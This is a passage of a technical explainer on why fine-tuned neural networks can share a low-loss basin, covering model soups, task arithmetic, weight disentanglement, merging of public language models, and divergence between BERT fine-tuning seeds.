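| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | After 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | After 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | After 20% |

These figures are based on error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 took longer to reach the threshold, and Inception-v3 didn't reach it at any split tested.

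Copies that separate later have less training left in which to move apart, which might have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving the copies a full-length run after the split, however late it came, and restarting the schedule of step sizes. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the results were indistinguishable from the originals, so the pattern depended on the state of the network at the split rather than the amount of training left.

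Singh and colleagues tracked how the barrier forms by measuring the error between two ResNet-20 copies throughout training. When the copies split at the start, a wide region of high error separated them from then on. When they split after one or two epochs (passes through the data), both improved together for a while, but within another 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge appeared between them and stayed. When they split at epoch 15, the ridge was little more than a bump. Copies that split earlier also finished at a wider angle to each other. These measurements fit the picture of hikers descending a mountain with many ridges, but that picture doesn't explain why the ridges exist.

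In all these experiments, the copies continued on the task they had already been learning. Fine-tuning changes the task, so the shared stretch of training has to be useful on data the network hasn't seen. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from checkpoints saved at different points of ImageNet pretraining. Later checkpoints were generally better starting points, but the improvement didn't closely follow their ImageNet accuracy. That accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the step size dropped, yet fine-tuning from the checkpoint just before a jump worked about as well as fine-tuning from the one just after. Final accuracy on doodles stopped improving around checkpoint 10, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept rising until about checkpoint 60.

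They interpret this as a sign that pretraining at some point enters the basin that the pretrained and fine-tuned models share. But the experiment measured accuracy and learning speed after fine-tuning, and both would also level off if further pretraining added no more useful features. To find when pretraining enters the basin, one would have to fine-tune pairs of networks from each checkpoint and measure the barrier between the two networks in each pair.

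Kwok and colleagues came closer to doing that, using pushed copies instead of different seeds. They pretrained ResNet-50 on one of the two CIFAR datasets and fine-tuned it on the other, starting from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining or from the final one. From the early checkpoint, the barriers were similar to those in ordinary training. From the final checkpoint they were much lower, even when the push was a tenth of the scale of the initial weights. For image classifiers, the benefit of a shared stretch of training therefore carries over to a new dataset. Going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse, so the benefit also depends on the pair of tasks.

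This explanation works less well for language models, where the most heavily pretrained BERT checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of five tasks. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may overfit the model to its pretraining data and leave it brittle. They point out that before fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was less accurate on those two tasks than the earlier ones. But one of the tasks has only two possible answers, and the three checkpoints scored 44%, 52% and 54% on it. These scores are all close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about how brittle the model was.

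### If the network were linear in its weights

A more mathematical explanation starts from how the outputs depend on the weights. For a small enough change $\delta$ to the base weights $\theta_0$, the output for an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(x;\theta_0+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\delta.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, though it can be a complicated function of $x$. If the approximation were exact, averaging two models' weights would give the same outputs as averaging their outputs. The usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the outputs, so the loss of the average is never more than the average of the losses. There would then be no barrier between the models, however far apart they were. The average would often do slightly better than either model, as Neyshabur and colleagues saw on some of the lines between their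 models.

The same reasoning shows what $\kappa$ depends on. For a network with one output and a single example with loss $\ell$, the curvature of the loss along a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$u^{\top}Hu = \ell''(f)\,(\nabla f\cdot u)^2 + \ell'(f)\;u^{\top}(\nabla^2 f)\,u.$$

The first term is never negative when the loss is convex. Any downward curvature must come from the second, which multiplies the slope of the loss, $\ell'(f)$, by how much the output bends as the weights change. The slope is small on examples that the network already fits well. So $\kappa$ is small if the network behaves almost linearly along the line or if the models on the line already fit the data, and starting from a pretrained checkpoint could help with both.

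Some evidence suggests that training is nearly linear. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Fort and colleagues, which found that a linear approximation describes training well after an early chaotic phase. In Kwok and colleagues' own tests, a wide, shallow network was the most stable, and they suggest this is because very wide networks behave more linearly. Crisostomi argues on theoretical grounds that the change fine-tuning makes to the weights is approximately a gradient. In the simplest case, one step of plain gradient descent on the whole dataset moves the weights by exactly the step size times the negative gradient at the base model. Two runs on the same data start with nearly the same gradient, which may be why the fine-tuned networks in the previous section had moved partly in the same direction.

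A strictly linear account can't be right for the chest X-rays, however. The linear approximation is best justified when the weights change so little that the internal features stay almost the same, but the last block of the network fine-tuned on the X-rays scored only 0.05 for similarity to the base. Two fine-tuned models can still have no barrier between them, as long as the second term in the formula doesn't outweigh the first by much anywhere on the line between them. They can meet that condition even when both have moved well outside the region where the base model's linear approximation holds.

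### Few directions and many solutions

Fine-tuning also seems to need very few of the directions available to it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this by restricting fine-tuning to a small random subspace. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of numbers, and they trained only $z$. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of $z$ that works nearly as well as training everything. For RoBERTa, a language model with more than 100 million weights, 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of full performance on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. They found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension, and that larger models tend to have a lower one after the same number of pretraining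 steps.

With just 200 random directions, the search could succeed only if good solutions were very plentiful. A random straight line through a room will almost certainly miss a stretched thread but will easily hit a wall, because the wall extends in two dimensions and the thread in only one. By the same logic, the set of good solutions around RoBERTa must extend in all but about 200 of the dimensions of its parameter space.

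A large set of solutions can still have barriers between its members. Suppose the loss is $(\lVert\theta\rVert^2-1)^2$, which is zero everywhere on a sphere of radius 1. Any straight line through a point inside the sphere reaches the surface, so the intrinsic dimension is one, the lowest possible. But on the straight line between two solutions on opposite sides of the sphere, the loss rises to 1 at the centre. Whether two runs end on opposite sides depends on where they start. From a point near the surface, gradient descent goes to the nearest part of the sphere every time, but from a point very close to the centre, a tiny push decides which way it goes. Low intrinsic dimension would therefore explain a shared basin only if the runs also start well to one side of the centre.

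Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how densely solutions surround a pretrained model. They took instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, added random noise to the weights, and tested the noisy copies on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles and programming. For a given margin $m$, they define the solution density as the probability that noise $\varepsilon$ raises the score $s$ by at least that margin:

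$$\delta(m) = \Pr\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\big].$$

The density rose steadily with model size, and in larger models it was high enough that guessing worked as a training method. Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the best 50, and let them vote on each answer. With equal training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods. However, the models trained with those methods answered each question only once, and they also improved when allowed to vote. Guessing failed on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and on models with no pretraining.

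Part of the gain was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised a 3-billion-weight model's score to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the model had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

A much smaller experiment suggests why pretraining creates so many nearby solutions. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise to its weights and tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise barely changed the shape of the output. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and noise couldn't improve it. The noisy copies continued the line in many different ways, some better than the original, only after pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and steps. Gan and Isola attribute this to the variety in the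 pretraining data.

Most of the useful copies were specialists that improved on some tasks and got worse on others. Gan and Isola point out that the loss surface can be flat on the pretraining data but much more uneven for each task, because the pretraining loss averages over all of them. So $\kappa$ can be small on the pretraining data and large on the fine-tuning data.

These results make it less surprising that fine-tuning can succeed without moving the weights far, but they describe models much farther from the pretrained checkpoint than light fine-tuning goes. The density measurements used a noise scale of 0.005 per weight, which moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 418. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions moved it only 3.14, so the noisy copies were about 130 times as far from their checkpoint. Gan and Isola also did not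 measure barriers between the specialists.

### What becomes of a small push

A random network behaves rather like a point near the centre of that sphere, since even a tiny push at the start of training leads to a barrier. Kwok and colleagues found this both for random pushes and for pushes in the direction of an extra training step, so the sensitivity at the start depends more on the network's state than on the direction of the push. The direction mattered more later in training.

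The simplest theory of such systems predicts that near a fixed point, where a linear approximation holds, the difference made by a small push grows exponentially at a rate set by the curvature. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues leave open what drives the growth instead.

Larger batches of training examples made the copies more stable, and so did raising the step size more gradually at the start. Weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight, made them less stable. Even a wide, shallow network whose step size rose gradually still had some barrier after a push to its random weights. The training recipe therefore affects how far copies separate, but none of the recipes tested could replace a pretrained start.

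The training recipe also affects how long the starting weights continue to influence a network. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different overall sizes. With plain gradient descent in small steps, all the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs hardly changed this gap. With Adam the gap was only 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned version of gradient descent it disappeared.

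Das and colleagues propose that, for optimizers like Adam, the influence of the size of the random starting weights fades with the sum of all the step sizes in a run. In their experiments, that sum is roughly 55. Kwok and colleagues used a close relative of Adam to fine-tune BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They took about 2,500 steps of at most 0.00002 each, for a total of about 0.05, which is around a thousand times less. The comparison is rough because the proposal concerns small image classifiers trained from random weights, but it suggests that a typical fine-tuning run is far too short to erase the influence of its starting weights. Barriers still appeared between the BERT copies, so a model can retain a great deal from its base without being linearly connected to other models fine-tuned from it.

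## Why can fine-tuned weights be averaged, added and subtracted?

Developers often fine-tune a base model many times with different settings, keep the copy that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. If there are no barriers between the copies, averaging their weights produces a working model, so the rejected copies are still useful. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "model soup" for this kind of average. Running a soup takes no more compute than running one model, whereas an ensemble, which runs every model and averages their predictions, takes more compute with each model added.

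### Averaging models trained on one task

The simplest recipe is a uniform soup, the plain average of all the fine-tuned models. A few bad models can spoil it, so Wortsman and colleagues mainly used a greedy soup:

1. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out validation data, and put the best one in the soup.
2. Add the next model on the list, average the weights of everything in the soup, and test the average on the same data.
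3. Keep the new model if accuracy hasn't fallen, and otherwise take it out again.
4. Carry on down the list to the end.

A greedy soup is therefore at least as accurate as the best single model on the validation data. On new data it could be worse, but on ImageNet it was slightly better. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three base models many times each, changing settings such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the random alterations of the images:

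| Base model | Fine-tuned models | Models in the greedy soup | Gain over the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72 | 5 | 0.7 points |
| ALIGN | 12 | 5 | 0.5 points |
| ViT-G | 58 | 14 | 0.2 points |

ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. ViT-G is a large image classifier from Google, and its soup reached 90.94% accuracy, a record at the time.

The uniform soup of all 72 CLIP models scored 79.97%, below the best single model's 80.38%. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly between models fine-tuned with high learning rates. Those models were also less accurate, so the greedy recipe left them out. But the uniform soup did best on five other test sets of sketches and other unusual images of the same kinds of object, even though it included the less accurate models. It averaged 51.45%, against 50.75% for the greedy soup and 47.83% for the best single model.

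The gains were smaller for language models. On four text-classification tasks, with 32 fine-tuned models for each, the greedy soup improved T5 by 0.1 to 0.8 points. It improved BERT on two of the tasks and left it unchanged on the other two.

Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between two models' changes from the base and found that the closer it was to a right angle, the more their average tended to improve on the individual models. Varying the settings between runs produced wider angles. So the best models for a soup have learned somewhat different things but still have no barrier between them.

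### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

An ensemble usually beats its members because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel. A soup can get much of the same benefit from a single network. To see why, take two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, let $\bar\theta$ be the average of their weights, and let $d = \theta_B - \theta_A$. The two models are then at $\bar\theta - d/2$ and $\bar\theta + d/2$. Expanding the output around the midpoint gives

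$$f(x;\bar\theta \pm \tfrac{1}{2}d) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) \pm \tfrac{1}{2}J(x)\,d + \tfrac{1}{8}\,d^{\top}\nabla^2 f\,d,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. When we average the two lines, the terms with $J(x)$ cancel, leaving

$$f(x;\bar\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x;\theta_A)+f(x;\theta_B)\big] - \tfrac{1}{8}\,d^{\top}\nabla^2 f\,d.$$

The soup's output equals the ensemble's, minus a correction that depends on how much the output curves along the line between the two models' weights. If the models are half as far apart, the correction is about a quarter as large.

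In the previous section's two-neuron example, the correction cancels the ensemble's output completely. The original and swapped networks both output $x$, so their ensemble does too. The output along the line between them is $(1-2\alpha)^2x$, whose second derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $8x$, so the correction is $8x/8 = x$.

Wortsman and colleagues used the same expansion to compare the losses. Let $L(\alpha)$ be the cross-entropy loss a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between the two models' raw scores for each class. Leaving out a factor they use to adjust the model's confidence, their result is

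$$L_{\text{soup}} - L_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\Big(-L''(\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p}\big[\Delta_Y(x)\big]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the soup's predicted probability for each class. The variance term is the part of $L''$ that comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy itself. Subtracting it leaves the effect of the bending outputs, which is the only thing that makes a soup differ from an ensemble.

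Near the top of a barrier the loss curves downwards, so $L''$ is negative and both terms raise the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. On the floor of a basin $L''$ is positive, and the soup beats the ensemble if this curvature is larger than the variance term. That term is small when the two models give similar scores or when the soup is confident in its answers. In tests on CLIP, the formula predicted the difference well once Wortsman and colleagues excluded the highest learning rate, which had taken models far from the base.

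A soup takes less compute to run than an ensemble, but it also gives different results. A greedy ensemble of the CLIP models scored 81.90% on ImageNet, against 81.03% for the greedy soup, but the soup was ahead by 1.3 points on the five unusual test sets. Ensembling 20 models that differed only in their seed also improved calibration, meaning that the confidence of the predictions matched their accuracy more closely, while averaging the same models' weights did not.

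### Adding and subtracting tasks

All the models in these soups had learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different tasks. They defined a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and built new models by adding task vectors to the base:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i.$$

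Here $\theta_i$ is the model fine-tuned on task $i$, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor chosen using held-out data. With $\lambda = 1/k$, the result is the average of the $k$ models. With $\lambda = 1$, it is $k$ times as far from the base as the average is, in the same direction.

They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite photographs. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so fine-tuning needed no new output layer. When they added two task vectors, the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy that the two fine-tuned models had on their own tasks. When they added all eight, the model kept 91.2%.

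Subtracting a task vector made the model worse at that task. For the largest CLIP model, the results averaged over the eight tasks were:

| Change to the base model | Accuracy on the task to forget | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Train the model to increase its loss on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% |

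The random vector did as much damage on ImageNet as the subtraction, which suggests the damage came from the length of the move. But the random vector caused very little forgetting, so the forgetting must have come from the direction of the move.

Ilharco and colleagues also used subtraction to make a model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

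Task vectors can substitute for missing labelled data. Ilharco and colleagues classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector for modelling Yelp text, and subtracted the vector for modelling Amazon text. With the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%.

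A shared basin can't by itself explain why addition and subtraction work. It means there is no loss barrier on the straight line between two models, but adding two task vectors with $\lambda = 1$ gives a model off that line, twice as far from the base as the midpoint. Subtracting a task vector gives a model on the opposite side of the base from the fine-tuned one.

### Why one task can leave another alone

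The linear, or first-order, approximation from the previous section gives a simple account of addition:

$$f\Big(x;\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\tau_i\Big) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{base}}) + \sum_i J(x)\,\tau_i,$$

with the derivatives $J(x)$ now taken at the base. Consider an input $x$ from task 1. The specialist for task 1 outputs about $f(x;\theta_{\text{base}}) + J(x)\tau_1$, and the sum of the two task vectors adds an extra term, $J(x)\tau_2$. If the combined model is to keep the specialist's answer, this extra term must be close to zero. So task arithmetic needs a second condition: each task vector should change the outputs on its own task's inputs and barely affect them elsewhere.

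A model with two weights is enough to show what happens without that condition. Let its output be $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, and start from a base of (0, 0). Task A has the single input (1, 0), for which the correct output is 1. Task B also has a single input, with a correct output of −2. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights only along the input, so the task vector for A is (1, 0). The result of adding the two vectors depends on B's input:

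| Input for task B | Task vector for B | Sum | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, −2) | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.6, −1.2) | (−0.6, −1.2) | −0.6 | −1.2 |

In the first row, neither task vector affects the other task's output, and the sum solves both tasks. In the second row, the vector for B lowers the output on A by 1.6, more than the vector for A raised it. No positive $\lambda$ fixes this, because the output on A stays negative. The tasks are still compatible, since the weights (1, −4.67) solve both almost exactly.

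There is no barrier between the two specialists in this example, on either task or on any other dataset, because the model is linear in its weights. On task A, the specialists' losses are 0 and 6.76, which average 3.38, and the model halfway between them has a loss of 1.69. But that model outputs −0.3 when the correct answer is 1. If one of the two models never learned the task, the weighted average of their losses is already high, so a merged model can have a lower loss than that and still be useless. Two models can therefore share a basin, on one task or several, and still give poor results when combined by task arithmetic.

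Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), and suggested that this is why they interfere so little. But orthogonality between task vectors isn't enough to prevent interference. Suppose task A has two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a target of 1, so its task vector is (1, 1). Task B has the input (1, −1) and a target of 2, so its task vector is (1, −1). The two vectors are orthogonal, but adding them gives (2, 0), which produces outputs of 2 and 0 on task A's inputs instead of 1 and 1. To avoid interfering with another task, a task vector must be orthogonal to the output's gradient at each of that task's inputs, and being orthogonal to the other task vector doesn't guarantee this.

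### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the required property weight disentanglement. In their definition, the network's output must split into separate parts,

$$f\Big(x;\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i\Big) = g_0(x) + \sum_i g_i(x;\alpha_i\tau_i),$$

where each $g_i$ is zero outside the inputs of task $i$, and $g_0$ is zero on the inputs of all the tasks. This is more general than the first-order account, because each $g_i$ can depend on its task vector in a nonlinear way.

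They tested whether the first-order account was enough for CLIP. First they fine-tuned three sizes of the model on Ilharco and colleagues' eight tasks in the ordinary way. Then they added up the task vectors in the real network and, separately, in its linear approximation around the base, choosing the best scaling factor for each. They also fine-tuned the linear approximation directly. The table gives the average accuracy of the smallest and largest models over the eight tasks:

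| Model | Smallest CLIP | Largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task vectors added in the real network | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| The same task vectors added in the linear approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Linear approximation fine-tuned directly | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The second and third rows differ by 14.3 and 9.9 points, so the real network must have used nonlinear effects as well as the first-order terms. The linear approximation was less accurate on the individual tasks, but it kept more of its single-task accuracy after addition (81.9% against 76.5% for the smallest model). Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore think that linear models are better disentangled, which would explain why fine-tuning the linear approximation directly gave the best results.

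They also measured disentanglement in the real network by checking how often adding a second task vector changed the model's answers on the first task. Answers rarely changed near the base, but changed much more often when the scaling factors were above 1. This is consistent with the best scaling factor usually being below 1.

Pretraining seems to create this property. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of the same design, starting from random weights. The smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy when trained on the tasks one at a time. Adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%. Barriers might explain that failure, since copies of a randomly initialized network usually have barriers between them. A linear approximation of the random network has no barriers, yet it also failed, averaging 27.8% on single tasks and only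 3.8% after addition. Interference between the tasks must have caused that second failure, so a failed merge doesn't show that there is a barrier.

Why would a pretrained network keep tasks apart? After one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the effect of task $i$ on the output for an input $x$ is

$$J(x)\,\tau_i = -\eta\sum_j J(x)\,J(x_j)^{\top}g_j,$$

where $x_j$ is a training example from task $i$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs on it. The effect vanishes if the gradients at $x$ are orthogonal to those at the training examples, or if the contributions cancel. The products $J(x)J(x_j)^{\top}$ form what is known as the neural tangent kernel. In CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the components of this kernel used to learn a satellite-image task were much stronger on satellite images than on photographs of cars. They leave open how pretraining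 brings this about.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that one property of a model can produce both weight disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors. Because that property is too abstract to enforce directly, the paper's method, OrthoReg, promotes orthogonality instead. Promoting orthogonality doesn't necessarily produce the underlying property, but the paper also proves that OrthoReg promotes disentanglement, and reports that it consistently improves several task-arithmetic methods.

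### How much fine-tuning is too much?

The model that performs best on its own task isn't always the best one to merge with others. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate lowered the accuracy of the combined model faster than that of the individual models. They also found that a task vector settles into its final direction early in fine-tuning. When they combined task vectors for handwritten digits and satellite images, the combined model's accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Crisostomi likewise distinguishes how well a model performs a task from how easily it merges.

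Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, derive a limit on the merged model's error that accounts for this. They split the error into two parts:

$$F(\theta)-f(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{F(\theta)-f(\theta)}_{\text{generalization}} + \underbrace{f(\theta)-f(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

$F$ is the loss on new data averaged over all the tasks, $f$ is the same average on the training data, and $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights that minimizes $f$. More fine-tuning steps reduce the optimization part, but they also make the merged weights more sensitive to individual training examples, so the upper limit on the generalization part grows in proportion to the number of steps $K$. The learning rate has a similar effect, with the limit growing as its square.

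In older theories of combining models, the optimization part typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the two parts were $a/\sqrt{K}$ and $bK$, the total would be lowest at $K = (a/2b)^{2/3}$, and fine-tuning beyond that point would make the merged model worse. Li and colleagues report that performance rose and then fell in this way in experiments with thousands of fine-tuned image classifiers.

They also prove that some methods for reducing interference lower the limit, including TIES, which drops the smaller entries of each task vector and then removes entries whose sign differs from the majority. Lowering the limit doesn't necessarily lower the error, though. Their experiments also used only image classifiers.

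### Merging public language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested TIES and five other methods on language models that nobody had prepared for merging. They took two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. For Llama-3.2-3B, these included models for mathematics, programming and home automation, and one for judging business pitches. They merged random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models, and then all 12, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With all 12 merged, accuracy changed as follows relative to the base, averaged over the four base models:

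| Method | Treatment of the task vectors | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | Averages them | +1.02 |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | Averages them, then strengthens the weaker directions | +1.07 |
| TIES | Keeps the largest 10% of entries, removes those with a minority sign, and averages the rest | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | Moves from the base towards the average, but less far if the vectors point in different directions | +0.13 |
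| TSV-Merge | Keeps the strongest directions of each, makes them orthogonal and adds them | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | Gives every direction of the combined vector equal strength | −5.36 |

The oldest and simplest method did about as well as any. This is surprising because only a quarter of the fine-tuned models it combined beat their own base, and on average the models were 1.11 points worse.

Hitit and colleagues' version of Task Arithmetic is closer to a uniform soup. Their software divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, so their setting of $\lambda = 1$ gives a plain average. When they turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as $\lambda$ rose. With the division on, accuracy stayed level for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1.9 but dropped sharply at $\lambda = 10$. For 12 models, that setting gives each task vector a weight of 0.83, which is nearly a full sum. These results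 support averaging the public models rather than adding their task vectors at full weight.

The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, which helps explain the difference. If 12 orthogonal vectors all have length $r$, their average has length $r/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29r$, while their sum has length $3.46r$. Averaging therefore keeps the merged model close to the base. Model Stock keeps it even closer. If the average cosine between the vectors is 0.01, its formula moves the model only 11% of the way from the base to the average, so the merged model is unlikely to perform much better or worse than the base.

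TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much farther. Their merged 8-billion-weight models were often more than 300 from the base, whereas the methods that gained accuracy or broke even generally stayed within 50. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these two methods pushed the models out of the base's basin, but they inferred this from distance and accuracy without measuring the loss along a line. They ran both methods at $\lambda = 1$, and the sweeps of $\lambda$ they report cover only Task Arithmetic and TIES. A smaller $\lambda$ might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

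TSV-Merge was also designed to combine models with distinct tasks, whereas the public models had overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes. Crisostomi develops the method on the grounds that task vectors, like gradients, have only a few strong directions in each layer. When Hitit and colleagues instead merged three mathematics models with three medical ones, the result was almost as good in each field as a merge of that field's models alone, though some of the more elaborate methods fell further short on the smaller Qwen model. Weight disentanglement would predict little interference here, because questions about algebra and anatomy are very different inputs.

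LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains a correction to it, written as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. This product is the layer's task vector, so merging LoRA models should average the products. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately can destroy the correction. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, both equal to 1 after one run and both equal to −1 after another. The correction is 1 in both runs, but the averaged factors are zero, and so is their product. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it changes the weight matrix directly.

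Averaging the products avoids the problem but can increase the correction's rank. The average of 12 rank-8 corrections can have a rank of up to 96, too high for a LoRA module of the original size. Neither choice prevents interference between tasks, which depends on $J(x)\tau$ whether $\tau$ comes from LoRA or from full fine-tuning.

### What a successful merge proves about the basin

Merging two models in equal parts is nearly a direct test for a barrier, because barriers are typically highest near the midpoint. Hitit and colleagues' results for pairs are therefore more informative about the basin than their results for all 12. On average, merged pairs scored almost the same as the base (−0.02 points), while the individual models scored 1.11 points below it. The merged pairs did better than the individual models for all four base models. This is evidence against large barriers between public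 descendants of the same language model, even ones fine-tuned on quite different data. The evidence is only indirect, because some pairs could have a barrier that the averages don't show, and benchmark accuracy can stay level while the loss rises.

Merging many models is a weaker test for loss barriers between them than merging two. If the task vectors are orthogonal and each has length $r$, the average of two models is $0.71r$ from the base, but the average of 12 is only $0.29r$ away. The average of 12 could work well because the loss is low close to the base, even if there were barriers between some of the models farther out.

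Greedy soups add a selection effect, because the recipe keeps only models that merge well. A successful soup of 5 of the 72 CLIP models therefore doesn't show that all 72 share a basin. The 67 rejected models may still lie in the same basin as the 5, since a model can also lower the soup's accuracy by being worse than the rest.

Wortsman and colleagues provide more direct evidence for CLIP. They measured the loss on ImageNet training images across the plane through the base model and two fine-tuned models, instead of at a single average. The contours formed one bowl, and its lowest point was not at any of the three models. The test error had the same shape.

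Even a direct test on one dataset leaves other behaviour unmeasured. The 12 versions of Llama-3.2-3B included one fine-tuned for safety and one whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse requests. The 16 benchmarks didn't measure refusals, so the merged model's score doesn't indicate how often it would refuse a harmful request.

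## When do models from one checkpoint separate?

Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can score almost the same on ordinary test data and still behave very differently elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, changing only the fine-tuning seed. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, and the model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On MNLI examples held back from training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

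The models differed much more on HANS, a diagnostic set that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick to expose shortcuts. In one pair, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the sentences share all their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The average was 19%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because most of the models tended to answer that the second sentence followed when the words matched.

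Some weaknesses were common to every seed, though. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers, yet none of the 100 models got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. A weakness they all shared must have come from the checkpoint or the MNLI data.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many minima that fit the training data equally well, and that the seed more or less arbitrarily determines which one a run reaches. They didn't examine the surface itself.

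### Two groups of BERT models

Juneja and colleagues took the same 100 models, picked the five best and the five worst on HANS pairs that share all their words, and measured the MNLI loss along the lines between their weights. They found little or no barrier among the best models or among the worst, but they did find barriers between the best and the worst. This was true even though the loss was measured on ordinary MNLI examples, on which all the models scored about the same.

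To compare all 100 models, they defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\beta<\gamma\le1} B\big(\theta(\beta),\theta(\gamma)\big).$$

Suppose the loss along the line between two models is 1.0 at both ends, 0.2 a quarter of the way along, 0.8 at the midpoint, 0.2 at three quarters, and never above 1.0. The barrier is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.6, the height of the hump between the two low points. The difference matters for fine-tuned models because the loss is often lower between them than at either one, so the barrier can be zero even when there is a hump. A convexity gap of zero means that the loss is convex along the whole line.

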